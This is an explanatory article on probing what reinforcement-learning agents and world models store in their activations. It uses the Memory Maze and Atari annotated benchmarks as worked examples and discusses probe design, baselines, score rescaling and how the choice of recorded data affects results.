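# Probing the Learned Representations of Agents with Offline Datasets

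## What it means to probe an agent

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds in its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. A researcher runs a trained network on many inputs, records the activations, and trains a second, much smaller model, called the probe, to predict some known fact from those activations alone. If the probe predicts the fact well on inputs it was not trained on, the activations must have carried information about that fact. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named linear classifiers of this kind "probes" and compared them to thermometers that take the temperature at many points in a network at once. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, recounts that language researchers were training similar classifiers at about the same time.

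An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Here it is usually a neural network, such as a robot controller or a program that plays a video game from the screen. The reward an agent earns measures how well it does its task, but gives only a rough idea of what information it has stored. For example, one agent may keep track of the cup it has to fetch, while another wanders until the cup comes into view. An offline dataset (recorded trajectories used without further interaction with the environment) helps a researcher distinguish these agents if it includes the true state of the environment at every step. The researcher can then test whether an agent's activations encode the cup's position when the camera does not show it.

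### Observations, histories and representations

The standard description of an agent's situation, which Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out in full, runs as follows. At time t the environment has a state s_t, which covers everything that matters for what happens next. The agent receives an observation o_t, which depends on the state, and takes an action a_t. The next state depends on the current state and on the action. Under partial observability the observation does not show the whole state: a camera facing a wall gives no picture of the room behind it. The agent therefore has to draw on its history,

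h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t).

The history gets longer with every step, so in practice a network compresses it into a fixed-length vector. This vector is the representation, z_t = φ(h_t), where φ is the part of the network that compresses the history. A recurrent network computes z_t from the previous representation, the last action and the new observation, so anything it carries forward from the past must fit in z_t. Papers also call this vector the hidden state, the latent state or the belief state.

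### Policies and world models

Researchers train the network that produces z_t in two main ways. A policy maps the history to actions, and reinforcement learning adjusts it so that the agent collects more reward. A world model is trained to predict what the agent will observe next, given its actions, and it can learn from recordings that contain no reward. (People use the term "world model" loosely, and Zhu lists learned simulators, video generators, and models that produce observations and actions together among its meanings.) Many agents contain both, and the policy takes the world model's representation as input.

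The training objective affects what z_t has to contain. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) formally compares what different objectives require. A network that only has to estimate future reward can give two histories the same representation if each action has the same best achievable future reward after both. A network that also has to predict future observations must keep any differences that affect those observations. The paper shows that an encoder good enough to predict observations is also good enough to estimate the best achievable reward, but the converse can fail. So one would expect a world model to store the pattern on the wallpaper and a reward-trained policy to drop it.

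*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally across a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, whether or not it was trained to predict. The proof assumes that the agent observes the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of the state and to agents that choose at random among actions. Both results show that the policy as a whole encodes this information, but not which activations hold it or in what form.

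Trained agents can also store less than these ideal encoders would, so what a network has stored needs to be measured in each case. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents to steer finite automata (machines that move between a few states as symbols arrive) without seeing the current state. For 86 of 103 automata in one family, a linear probe failed to recover the state from the trained policy by Allchin's standard, even though the same architecture could represent the state when trained on it directly. Most of those agents also earned little reward.

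### The probe and its scores

To build a probe, a researcher first picks a probe target y_t, a fact from the recorded true state, such as the coordinates of a ball. The researcher then runs the network over the recorded trajectories, saves z_t at every step and pairs it with y_t. The probe g is a function with adjustable parameters ψ, and training looks for the ψ that makes the average loss as small as possible:

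L(ψ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ( g_ψ(z_t), y_t ).

Here N is the number of recorded steps, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, usually squared error for a coordinate or cross-entropy for a category. Cross-entropy grows as the probe assigns less probability to the right answer. A linear probe outputs a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, g(z) = Wz + b. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe has one or more nonlinear hidden layers between the activations and the output.

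The network under study is frozen while the probe trains, so only the probe's parameters, ψ, change. Neural network training ordinarily sends a correction signal, the gradient, back through every layer that contributed to an output, so the researcher has to stop the gradient at the representation z_t. Otherwise the network would reshape its representation to suit the probe, and a good score would show only that the network can learn the fact when given the answers. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives a training loss for linear probes that predict rewards and expert actions, with the encoder's parameters held fixed.

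Four scores turn up again and again, all of them computed on held-out data, meaning recordings that the researcher kept out of the probe's training:

- Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct.
- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared gap between prediction and truth, so lower is better.
- R² is one minus the ratio of the MSE to the variance of the true values, which gives 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe that always answers with the average, and a negative number for anything worse.
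- Pearson r measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Pearson r is the least strict of these for a numerical target. If the true positions are 2, 4 and 6 and a probe predicts 1, 2 and 3, r is 1, while R² is −0.75. The two agree when the predictions are nearly exact. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which introduces a world model that learns from pixels, reports MSE and Pearson r for both linear and MLP probes. An independent reproduction, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), used 4,000 frames from an arena with two rooms separated by a wall with a door. It fitted a linear probe for the agent's position on 80% of the frames, and the probe reached an R² of 0.9977 and a Pearson r of 0.9988 on the rest.

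Here, a fact is decodable if a given kind of probe predicts it on held-out data better than the relevant baselines do. For example, if 80% of the answers are the same, a probe with 80% accuracy does no better than always guessing that answer.

### A toy corridor

In a toy example, an agent walks through a corridor of ten cells, numbered 1 to 10, with a key in one of them. The agent sees only the cell it stands in. It starts in cell 1, walks right, passes the key in cell 3 and continues to cell 7. Its representation consists of three numbers. The first is the agent's position divided by ten. The second is the number of steps from the agent to the key, negative if the key is to the left; the network sets it to 0 when the key comes into view and updates it with every step after that. The third is the brightness of the ceiling light.

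| Agent's cell | Key in view | Representation z_t |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | (0.3, 0, 0.8) |
| 4 | no | (0.4, −1, 0.8) |
| 7 | no | (0.7, −4, 0.6) |

In cell 7 the agent observes an empty cell, which would look the same wherever the key was. The key's cell can still be computed from the representation, since 10 × 0.7 + 1 × (−4) + 0 × 0.6 = 3. A linear probe with the weights 10, 1 and 0 gives the correct cell at every step after the agent has passed the key. The researcher does not know these weights in advance, so they are learned from many recorded walks, with the key's cell varying between walks. (If the key were always in cell 3, a probe could answer 3 every time and ignore z_t.) None of the three numbers in z_t is the key's cell, so someone who inspected them one at a time could easily miss that the network was tracking the key.

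### Task-specific and task-agnostic information

If the agent is rewarded for picking up the key, the key's cell is task-specific information because the reward depends on it directly. The length of the corridor is task-agnostic because it is a fact about the environment that holds whatever the task. Changing the reward changes which information is task-specific. If the agent were instead rewarded for standing under the brightest light, brightness would become task-specific and the key would no longer matter.

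Task-agnostic information can still help an agent with its task. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduced the Memory Maze, a benchmark of random 3D mazes in which the agent earns a reward only for touching an object of the requested colour. No reward depends directly on the floor plan, but an agent that has stored it can take the shortest path. If two mazes have the object in the same place but the walls in different places, turning left may be the best move in one and a waste of time in the other. The best achievable reward after turning left then differs between the mazes, so by the criterion from Ni and colleagues, even a network that only has to estimate reward must represent them differently.

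There is direct evidence that reward training tends to reduce the information an agent holds about things that have no bearing on the best achievable reward. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) studies the T-Maze, which is similar to the toy corridor. The first observation shows whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end, and the agent has to remember this while it walks the length of the corridor. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to estimate future reward and measured the mutual information between the hidden state and the belief, which is the probability distribution over true states given the history. With a corridor of length 50, the maximum is 6.67 bits, and the best networks reached about 6.5. They then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward.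 During training, information about the position and the treasure rose, while information about the drifting variables fell. With four such variables, the hidden state still held more bits about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them.

### Stored, easy to extract, used

People draw three different conclusions from a good probe score, often without separating them. The first is that the information is stored, meaning that some function of z_t, however complicated, can recover it. The second is that the information is easy to extract, meaning that a simple function such as a weighted sum can recover it. The third and strongest is that the agent uses the information, so changing it would change what the agent does.

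Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between storing information and making it easy to extract by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw code. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would warn someone in time to run away. Similarly, a layer of a network cannot contain more information about the input than the layer that feeds it, but it can make that information easier to extract. When Alain and Bengio placed linear probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last.

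In the corridor, suppose the network kept the distance to the key and the side it lies on as two separate numbers, 4 and −1. The offset is their product, which no weighted sum can compute, so a linear probe would do poorly on it, while an MLP probe could do well. This is why *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), a follow-up to LeWorldModel, reports both scores, using the linear one to measure how directly accessible the information is and the MLP one to test whether it is present in some nonlinear form. The difference can be large. In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) probed a world model that keeps a grid of features for the floor around the agent, looking for the locations of coloured blocks that had left the camera's view. A linear probe that read one cell of the grid at a time found 66% of them, and a large convolutional probe that read the whole grid found 89%. McMillen and Yilmaz conclude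 that the larger probe computed part of the answer itself, which is a long-standing concern about powerful probes.

The claim that an agent's memory stores some information is weak on its own, because a memory that saves everything trivially stores all that the agent has seen. A low probe score is also hard to interpret, because the information may be missing or may be stored in a form the probe cannot decode. Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, tested one memory design that kept every past vector. They decoded maps from it less well than from a design that merged new information with old, and suspected that the information was present but hard to extract.

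A probe alone cannot show whether the agent uses the information. Belinkov attributes this to the method, since researchers train the probe separately from the original model, and the probe's score does not measure how that model later uses its activations. The information could be left over from earlier processing, as the interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, also distinguish between everything that can be decoded from a network and the part that its later computations use.

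Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, found models whose probe results did not match their forecasts. They trained world models on a simulated finger pushing objects that looked identical but differed in drag, the force that slows a gliding object. A linear probe recovered drag from one model much less well than the sensor data allowed, yet that model's forecast glide distances shortened with drag at almost exactly the true rate. The probe recovered drag almost perfectly from another model, but its forecast glides got longer as drag increased, when they should have gotten shorter.

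So a probe alone gives evidence about whether information is stored and how easy it is to extract. Showing that an agent uses the information requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the activations. For example, when the agent is in cell 7 of the corridor, we could overwrite the −4 with +2 and see whether it now sets off to the right.

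## A full example: what world models remember of a maze

In the Memory Maze, as in the toy corridor, an agent does better if it remembers things it can no longer see. Pasukonis and colleagues released the environment with everything a probing study needs: recorded trajectories with the true state at every step, a fixed probe design and a scoring rule. They used these to measure how much of a maze several world models store as an agent moves through it. The probes only measure storage, but a separate experiment, in which the researchers trained an agent on the probe's labels, gives some evidence about whether better storage leads to better behaviour.

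### The task

The agent moves through rooms and corridors and receives a first-person image of 64 × 64 pixels at each step. Each maze contains several objects of different colours, and the colour of a border around the image shows which one to find next. When the agent touches that object, it earns a reward of 1 and the border changes to the colour of the next randomly chosen object. Touching any other object has no effect. The walls and objects stay in place for the whole episode, which lasts a fixed number of steps. Each episode has a new random maze.

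An agent without memory has to search for the requested object every time, so it collects fewer rewards. Pasukonis and colleagues recorded one human player for ten episodes in each size of maze. The player collected rewards slowly at first and faster after learning the layout. They used an oracle as the upper limit, an agent that has the complete floor plan from the start and always takes the shortest path.

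| Maze | Objects | Rooms | Steps per episode | Human score | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 3 | 3–4 | 1,000 | 26.4 | 34.8 |
| 11×11 | 4 | 4–6 | 2,000 | 44.3 | 58.0 |
| 13×13 | 5 | 5–6 | 3,000 | 55.5 | 74.5 |
| 15×15 | 6 | 9 | 4,000 | 67.7 | 87.7 |

The Memory Maze avoids some problems with earlier memory tests. DeepMind Lab, an older set of 3D tasks, has a skyline in the background, so an agent can tell where it is without remembering anything. T-Maze tasks require only one bit of memory, and many of them start the agent so far from the goal that it rarely gets there by chance. In the Memory Maze, the agent sometimes starts close to the object it has to find, so it earns some reward early in training and can then improve by remembering more.

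### The recordings and their labels

One offline dataset comes from 9×9 mazes and the other from 15×15 mazes. Each has 30,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps, with 29,000 for training and 1,000 for evaluation. Episodes in the larger maze normally last 4,000 steps, but Pasukonis and colleagues kept the trajectories short to include more mazes without making the download too big. The mazes are random, so a probe cannot do well on the evaluation set by memorising floor plans from the training set.

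A scripted planner controlled the agent during recording. It picked a random point in the maze, found a path there by breadth-first search and followed it with some random noise in its actions. The researchers chose a planner over a trained agent because they wanted varied routes that loop back to earlier places, and data that would not favour some methods over others.

At every step the files hold what the agent receives (the image, its last action and its last reward) and a set of labels that it never receives:

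| Label | Form | Role in the probing benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Wall layout | 9×9 or 15×15 grid, wall or no wall | Probe target |
| Object locations relative to the agent | Two coordinates per object | Probe target |
| Agent's position | Two coordinates | Extra input to the probe |
| Agent's heading | Unit vector | Extra input to the probe |
| Object locations in maze coordinates | Two coordinates per object | None |
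| Location of the object to find next | Two coordinates, in both systems | None |

### The targets and the probe

The four benchmarks combine two probe targets, walls and objects, with two maze sizes. In the Walls benchmarks, the probe predicts whether each tile of the grid is a wall, and the score is the share of tiles it gets right. In the Objects benchmarks, it predicts where each object is relative to the agent, and the score is the mean squared error averaged over the objects. The wall layout is task-agnostic information, while the object locations are task-specific.

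The researcher trains a world model on the recorded images and actions, without the labels, then freezes it and trains the probe. The benchmark specifies the probe, an MLP with four hidden layers of 1,024 units each, so that scores for different models are comparable.

The probe also receives the agent's true position and heading, together called its pose. It needs the pose because the grid uses the maze's own coordinates, which the first-person images don't reveal. For example, if the world model has stored that there is a wall two tiles ahead, the probe needs the agent's tile and heading to mark that wall on the grid.

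The four benchmarks therefore do not test self-location. A model could get a high score on Walls without any representation of its position that a probe could decode. The Objects benchmarks come closer to doing so, because the direction and distance to each object change whenever the agent moves, but the probe can still use the supplied pose to work out part of the answer. The dataset has the labels for a direct test. A researcher could make the pose the probe's target instead of its input, perhaps measuring it from the agent's starting point, since the agent has no way to learn the maze's coordinates.

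Only the second half of each trajectory counts towards the score. During the first 500 steps the agent is still exploring, and a model cannot remember rooms the agent has not visited. Pasukonis and colleagues chose this cut-off so that a model with perfect memory could reach 100% on Walls and an error of 0 on Objects. A perfect score is more plausible in the 9×9 maze than in the 15×15 one, where some of the nine rooms may still be unvisited after 500 steps.

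### Models, baselines and results

The main model tested was the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), the world model inside Dreamer, an agent that learns its policy from trajectories the model generates. The researchers trained it in two ways. Ordinary training used sequences of 48 steps and reset the memory to zero at the start of each one. Truncated backpropagation through time (TBTT) kept the memory from one sequence to the next. In the evaluation, both versions carried their memory through all 1,000 steps, so any difference between them came from what they had learned to keep.

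A third model, VAE+GRU, learned in two stages. First, a variational autoencoder (VAE) learned to compress single images into short vectors. Then a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard recurrent network, learned to predict the next vector from the past ones.

Three baselines help to interpret the scores:

- The constant baseline ignores its input and always predicts the average of the training set.
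- The no-memory baseline gives the probe the VAE's vector for the current image, so it can only use what is in view.
- The supervised baseline has the same architecture as VAE+GRU, but the probe's gradient flows back into the whole network, so the network learns to store exactly what the probe needs.

| | 9×9 walls (accuracy, %) | 15×15 walls (accuracy, %) | 9×9 objects (MSE) | 15×15 objects (MSE) |
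|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80.8 | 78.3 | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| No memory | 84.1 | 78.7 | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| RSSM | 89.0 | 80.0 | 8.3 | 39.5 |
| VAE+GRU (TBTT) | 90.0 | 80.2 | 7.8 | 34.9 |
| RSSM (TBTT) | 94.0 | 80.5 | 6.2 | 33.8 |
| Supervised | 99.7 | 88.5 | 0.3 | 9.2 |

All three world models beat the no-memory baseline on every benchmark, so they all stored some information about parts of the maze that were out of view. RSSM (TBTT) did best on every benchmark. Its lead over the ordinary RSSM was 5 points on 9×9 walls but only half a point on 15×15 walls, where no model was far above the baseline.

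### Rescaling the scores

The constant baseline gets about 80% on Walls because most tiles are the same in nearly every maze. Raw accuracy therefore makes a poor memory look good. A better measure is how far a model gets from the no-memory baseline towards the supervised one:

rescaled score = (model − no-memory) / (supervised − no-memory)

A score of 0 means the model adds nothing to the current view, and a score of 1 means it does as well as the supervised network. The formula also works for errors, where lower is better, because the numerator and the denominator are then both negative. For RSSM (TBTT) it gives:

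- 9×9 walls: (94.0 − 84.1) / (99.7 − 84.1), or about 63%
- 15×15 walls: (80.5 − 78.7) / (88.5 − 78.7), or about 18%
- 9×9 objects: (17.2 − 6.2) / (17.2 − 0.3), or about 65%
- 15×15 objects: (56.2 − 33.8) / (56.2 − 9.2), or about 48%

Memory contributes little to the 80.5% accuracy of RSSM (TBTT) on the large maze. Of the 225 tiles in the 15×15 grid, the constant baseline gets about 176 right. The no-memory baseline, which uses the current view, gets one more, and the memory of RSSM (TBTT) adds about four to that. The supervised network gets about 22 more tiles than the no-memory baseline. On the 9×9 grid, which has only 81 tiles, the memory of RSSM (TBTT) adds eight.

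On the rescaled scores for the large maze, RSSM (TBTT) made almost half of the possible gain on objects but less than a fifth on walls. The objects may have been easier to retain because a 15×15 maze has only six of them, so their locations come to twelve numbers, while the floor plan is spread over many more tiles and the model has to piece it together from many views. The experiment does not test this explanation.

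The supervised score is a ceiling only for what a VAE and a GRU of a certain size could learn to store when given the answers, and a different architecture might store more. If we replace the supervised score on 15×15 walls with a perfect 100%, the figure for RSSM (TBTT) falls from 18% to about 8%. Neither denominator is clearly right. The supervised score may be too low because the network is too weak, and 100% may be too high because the recordings may not show the whole maze in time.

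### How much of the work the probe does

A probe with four hidden layers is powerful enough that it might compute the map itself. Pasukonis and colleagues first tried a linear probe, which did poorly, partly because a weighted sum cannot combine the stored information with the agent's pose as the task requires. On 9×9 walls, accuracy rose as they added layers, up to four, and further layers helped little. This plateau is some evidence that the probe does not compute the map itself, because a probe that could reconstruct the map from any trace of the past would probably keep improving with more layers.

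They also trained the four-layer probe on an untrained RSSM with random weights. This network still received the images and actions and updated its memory at each step, so its state depended on the whole history. The probe scored only slightly above the constant baseline of 80.8%. The 94% for the trained RSSM therefore depends on what the network learned, and neither the probe nor the supplied pose can account for it alone.

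This is good evidence that the trained model stores much of the floor plan of a small maze, though not that the floor plan is easy to extract, since the linear probe failed. The researchers reported both checks for only one benchmark and did not use control tasks, in which a probe is trained on arbitrary labels to show how much it can learn by itself.

### Training an agent on the probe's targets

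The world models in these tests learned from recordings and never chose an action. Pasukonis and colleagues also trained complete agents in the maze, for 100 million steps each. In one version of Dreamer, they added the loss for predicting object locations to the world model's training and let its gradient flow into the network. This is not allowed in probing, but they wanted to make the agent store more and see whether it then earned more reward.

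| Average reward per episode | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer (TBTT) | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| Dreamer (TBTT) with the object loss | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |

In the 11×11 maze the score rose from 31.4 to 44.5, about the same as the human player's 44.3. In the 9×9 maze Dreamer was already close to the oracle, so it had little room to improve. Pasukonis and colleagues conclude that memory was what held the agent back. The results fit this well, since the task, the policy's training and the number of steps were the same.

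Part of the gain may come from the extra loss also training the network to judge the direction and distance of objects it can currently see, which would help even an agent with no memory. A comparison run with labels only for visible objects would have separated the two effects. The experiment also changes the whole course of training, whereas an intervention would change only a trained agent's activations. It therefore shows that agents trained to store object locations do better, but not that a particular agent acts on the locations a probe decodes from it.

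In the largest maze, the agent with the extra loss scored only 14.7, against 67.7 for the human player, so object locations were not the only obstacle there. It also scored below IMPALA, which learns a policy directly from reward without a world model. Pasukonis and colleagues suggest that reward training led IMPALA to keep only what the task requires, while Dreamer's world model stored as much information as possible and so retained it for less time. This agrees with Ni and colleagues' theoretical point that a network must keep more information to predict observations than to estimate reward. But Pasukonis and colleagues did not probe IMPALA, so its advantage could have other causes.

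### Later scores

These scores date from 2022, and later models have largely solved the small maze. *Facing Off World Model Backbones* (Deng, Park and Ahn, 2023) reran the four probing benchmarks with newer world models. TSSM-XL uses a Transformer, which uses attention to retrieve information from stored past steps. S4WM and S5WM use state-space layers, which carry information forward through a linear update designed to preserve it over long sequences.

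| | 9×9 walls (accuracy, %) | 15×15 walls (accuracy, %) | 9×9 objects (MSE) | 15×15 objects (MSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5WM | 98.3 | 81.8 | 1.8 | 25.3 |
| RSSM (TBTT), new run | 95.0 | 81.7 | 5.4 | 32.6 |
| S4WM | 88.4 | 80.2 | 8.9 | 34.8 |
| TSSM-XL | 86.4 | 79.8 | 10.2 | 35.1 |

Rescaled with the no-memory and supervised scores from 2022, S5WM scores about 91% on both 9×9 benchmarks, 66% on 15×15 objects and 32% on 15×15 walls. These figures are approximate because Deng and colleagues used newer code and a slightly different probe, and did not rerun those two baselines. The difference in code matters most on 15×15 walls, where the new run of RSSM (TBTT) scored 1.2 points more than the original and S5WM beat that new run by only 0.1. So most of the apparent progress on that benchmark came from a better implementation of the old model.

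S4WM scored below RSSM (TBTT) on all four benchmarks, although it was much better at predicting future images. In a related test, the models were shown a tour of four connected rooms and then had to predict the next 500 images from the actions alone. S4WM's squared error was 44.0, compared with 219.4 for RSSM (TBTT). Deng and colleagues suspect that S4WM's probe scores were low because of where they probed the network, since S5WM did far better when they probed its recurrent state. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that S4WM had lost information about the maze.

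S5WM's results appear to be the most recent published scores on the probing benchmarks. More recent papers often use the Memory Maze to test image prediction instead. *Composition of Memory Experts for Diffusion World Models* (2026) uses 30,000 trajectories of 1,000 frames to test video generators. *On Memory* (Laird and Clark, 2025) compares twenty ways to add memory to a Transformer by how well the model recalls past scenes in its imagined future.

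Image prediction needs no labels for training or scoring, but a model can sometimes predict a plausible wall without remembering it. *Hierarchical Spatiotemporal World Modeling with Content-Adaptive Spatial Addressing* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using the agent's recorded position to score views of revisited places separately from views of new ones. The test also gives the model part of the pose, the agent's true heading, at every step.

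Agents that play the game have also improved. *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (Samsami, Zholus et al., 2024) gave Dreamer a world model with state-space layers and called the result Recall to Imagine (R2I). After 400 million training steps, R2I beat the human player in every maze except the largest. The best scores now come from *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026), which keeps training R2I during each test episode on a mix of its latest experience and its old training data. This raised R2I's score in the 15×15 maze from 42.0 to 54.1, about 80% of the human score, and in the 13×13 maze from 60.1 to 63.0, compared with 55.5 for the human player. The 15×15 maze is still hard for both agents and probed world models, but the gap to the human player is much smaller than it was in 2022.

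The method of Burchi and colleagues is also difficult to probe, because their agent stores part of what it learns about a maze in weights that change during the episode. A standard probe reads activations, on the assumption that the same frozen network produced them in every maze. If the probe did poorly on this agent, the floor plan might be in the weights, or the activations might have changed meaning since the probe was trained.

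## Recording the data and choosing what to decode

The Memory Maze comes with recordings, labels and a train-test split. In another environment, a researcher has to decide who controls the agent during recording, which facts to label, which coordinates to use, and how to divide the recordings between training and testing. These choices can change a probe's score even when the network stays the same. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, probe scores for the same encoders ranged from 0.9305 to 0.9974 in the training logs, but differed by only 0.0006 when the encoders were evaluated on identical frames with a single protocol.

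### The Atari annotated benchmark

In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) built a probing benchmark from 22 Atari 2600 games. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, and an emulator gives access to all of them at every step. Commented versions of the games' code explain what many of the bytes hold, such as the position of the ball in Pong or the room number in Montezuma's Revenge. Anand and colleagues used these comments to label about 300 variables, which they sorted into the player's location, small objects such as balls, other objects such as enemies, the score and other displays, and a miscellaneous group.

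A variable that hardly ever changes is a poor target, so the researchers removed every variable with an entropy below 0.6. Entropy is H = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the share of frames in which the variable has its i-th value. It is 0 for a constant and grows as the values become more numerous and more evenly spread. This filter would remove a switch that is off in 90% of frames, which has an entropy of 0.33 with natural logarithms (0.47 in bits), but would keep one that is off in half of them.

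For each remaining variable, they trained a linear classifier on 35,000 frames to predict which of a byte's 256 possible values the variable held, then tested it on 10,000 frames. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of the classifier's guesses of a value that are right) and recall (the share of that value's true occurrences that the classifier finds). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It penalises a classifier that ignores rare values. Always guessing the most common value gave an average accuracy of 0.24 but an average F1 of only 0.14.

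The researchers recorded one set of frames from an agent that chose its actions at random. They recorded a second set from an agent trained for 50 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and replaced 20% of its actions with random ones for variety.

| Mean F1 over 22 games | Random agent's frames | PPO agent's frames |
|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 0.14 | 0.11 |
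| Untrained convolutional network | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| VAE | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Pixel prediction | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| CPC | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| ST-DIM | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Supervised network | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| PPO agent's own features | – | 0.27 |

CPC and ST-DIM are contrastive methods, which train an encoder to distinguish frames that belong together in time from frames that do not. ST-DIM, which the paper introduced, also compares small patches of the frames. All the scores, including the supervised network's, were lower on the PPO agent's frames, though the ranking of the methods stayed almost the same. Scores on data collected by different agents are therefore not comparable.

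The untrained network scored 0.44 because even random filters preserve much of an image. The VAE did slightly worse, probably because a ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out hardly affects the training loss. These scores are averages, and the scores for individual facts differ widely. Boxing shows a clock on screen, and CPC's encoder could nearly satisfy its training objective by storing the time. Its F1 was 0.79 for the clock but only 0.19 and 0.04 for the player's two coordinates.

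The PPO agent's features scored 0.27, worse than the untrained network's. In Montezuma's Revenge, they scored 0.07 against 0.68, but the agent had never earned any reward there, so it had little to learn from. Their score of 0.09 in Pong is harder to explain, because the agent won by the maximum margin of 21 points, which it could hardly do without some information about the ball. The score may be low because a 256-way classifier counts a miss by one pixel as fully wrong, or because the features held the information in a form that a linear probe could not extract. Anand and colleagues call the results preliminary and say that they need thorough investigation with other policies and models.

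These labels mostly describe what is on the screen, so the benchmark requires almost no memory, as Pasukonis and colleagues point out.

### Who controls the agent during recording

If the label is a fact about the environment, a policy other than the studied agent's can collect the data, because the frozen network processes the recorded observations and actions as if it had taken those actions itself. That policy still determines which situations the data contain and which facts occur together in them.

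Random actions have no goal, so they create few accidental correlations, but they tend to keep the agent near its starting point. This does little harm in a small environment. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps in each of three simple physics simulations: a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a two-jointed arm. To cover a broad range of states, they used a random policy in which each action resembles the last, so the pushes do not immediately cancel out. In a large maze, a random walker would spend most of its time in the first few rooms. On the Atari benchmark, this would also change the list of labels, because the room number has zero entropy if the agent never leaves the first room.

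A trained agent gets further but repeats its habits, so the data lacks the states it avoids. A scripted planner can go anywhere, but its destinations must not reveal what the probe is meant to decode. If the planner in the Memory Maze had always walked to the requested object, the object would have been directly ahead of the agent throughout the last straight stretch. A probe for the object's position relative to the agent could then get the direction right without using the representation, leaving only the distance to find. A probe for the object's position on the map could place it on the line along the agent's heading, because the benchmark supplies the agent's true position and heading as inputs. Pasukonis and colleagues avoided this problem by sending the planner to random points.

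Robot recordings contain many such regularities because demonstrators repeat a few tasks in similar scenes. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) considers a probe for the height of the object named in an instruction. (A vision-language-action, or VLA, model is a robot policy that turns camera images and an instruction into actions.) If the red mug was the only target in the training data, the probe may have learned to output the mug's height whatever the instruction. The paper's test is to replace "pick up the red mug" with "pick up the blue bowl" and check, without retraining the probe, whether its output switches to the bowl's height.

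Objects also tend to lie in the same place. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) therefore scores clips with the target near its usual position for the task separately from clips with the target further away, where a probe that had only learned the usual position would do badly. When the probe predicts an object's future position, *AdaPolicy* (2026) removes the stretches in which the object does not move, because the probe could get those right by copying the current position.

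Some labels depend on the agent's own behaviour. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) trains probes to predict, from an agent's hidden state, where the agent was or will be a given number of steps away. Other researchers have decoded the planned moves of an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Labels for future moves must come from recordings of the same agent at the same checkpoint (saved version of its weights). If a random policy chose the actions instead, they would be unpredictable by design, and if a planner chose them, the agent under study might have no way to anticipate the route. Even random actions added for variety make these labels harder to predict. If 20% of actions are replaced, as in the Atari recordings, the chance that the agent itself chose all of the next five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

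The recordings also have to look like the network's training images, and a probe may score well even when they don't. The reproduction of LeWorldModel in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* accidentally used a 32-pixel debugging version of the arena, which looked almost the same as the real one. In the network's representation, its frames were 25 times further from the training frames than the training frames were from each other. Planning with the model did worse than acting at random, but the position probe still reached an R² of 0.99.

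### What to label

The same score can mean different things for different targets.

| Probe target | Task-specific or task-agnostic | What a good score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Visible fact, such as the position of an object in view | Task-specific if the reward depends on it | The encoder preserved this part of the image |
| Remembered fact, such as the position of an object out of view | Task-specific if the reward depends on it | The network carried information forward from earlier observations |
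| Static layout, such as the floor plan | Task-agnostic | The network stored and combined information from many views |
| Self-location | Task-agnostic, unless the reward is for being in a certain place | The network recognises places or keeps track of its own movement |
| Reward | Task-specific | The representation separates rewarding situations from others |
| Expert action | Task-specific | The representation contains information that predicts the expert's choice |

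Visible facts are the easiest to decode, but decoding them gives the weakest evidence of learning. In *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, An, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the representation of a robot's world model. In a single-arm task, the probes located the object to within about 30 mm. Features from a standard image classifier that had never seen the task gave the same error, so training the world model on the task had not made the object's position easier to decode.

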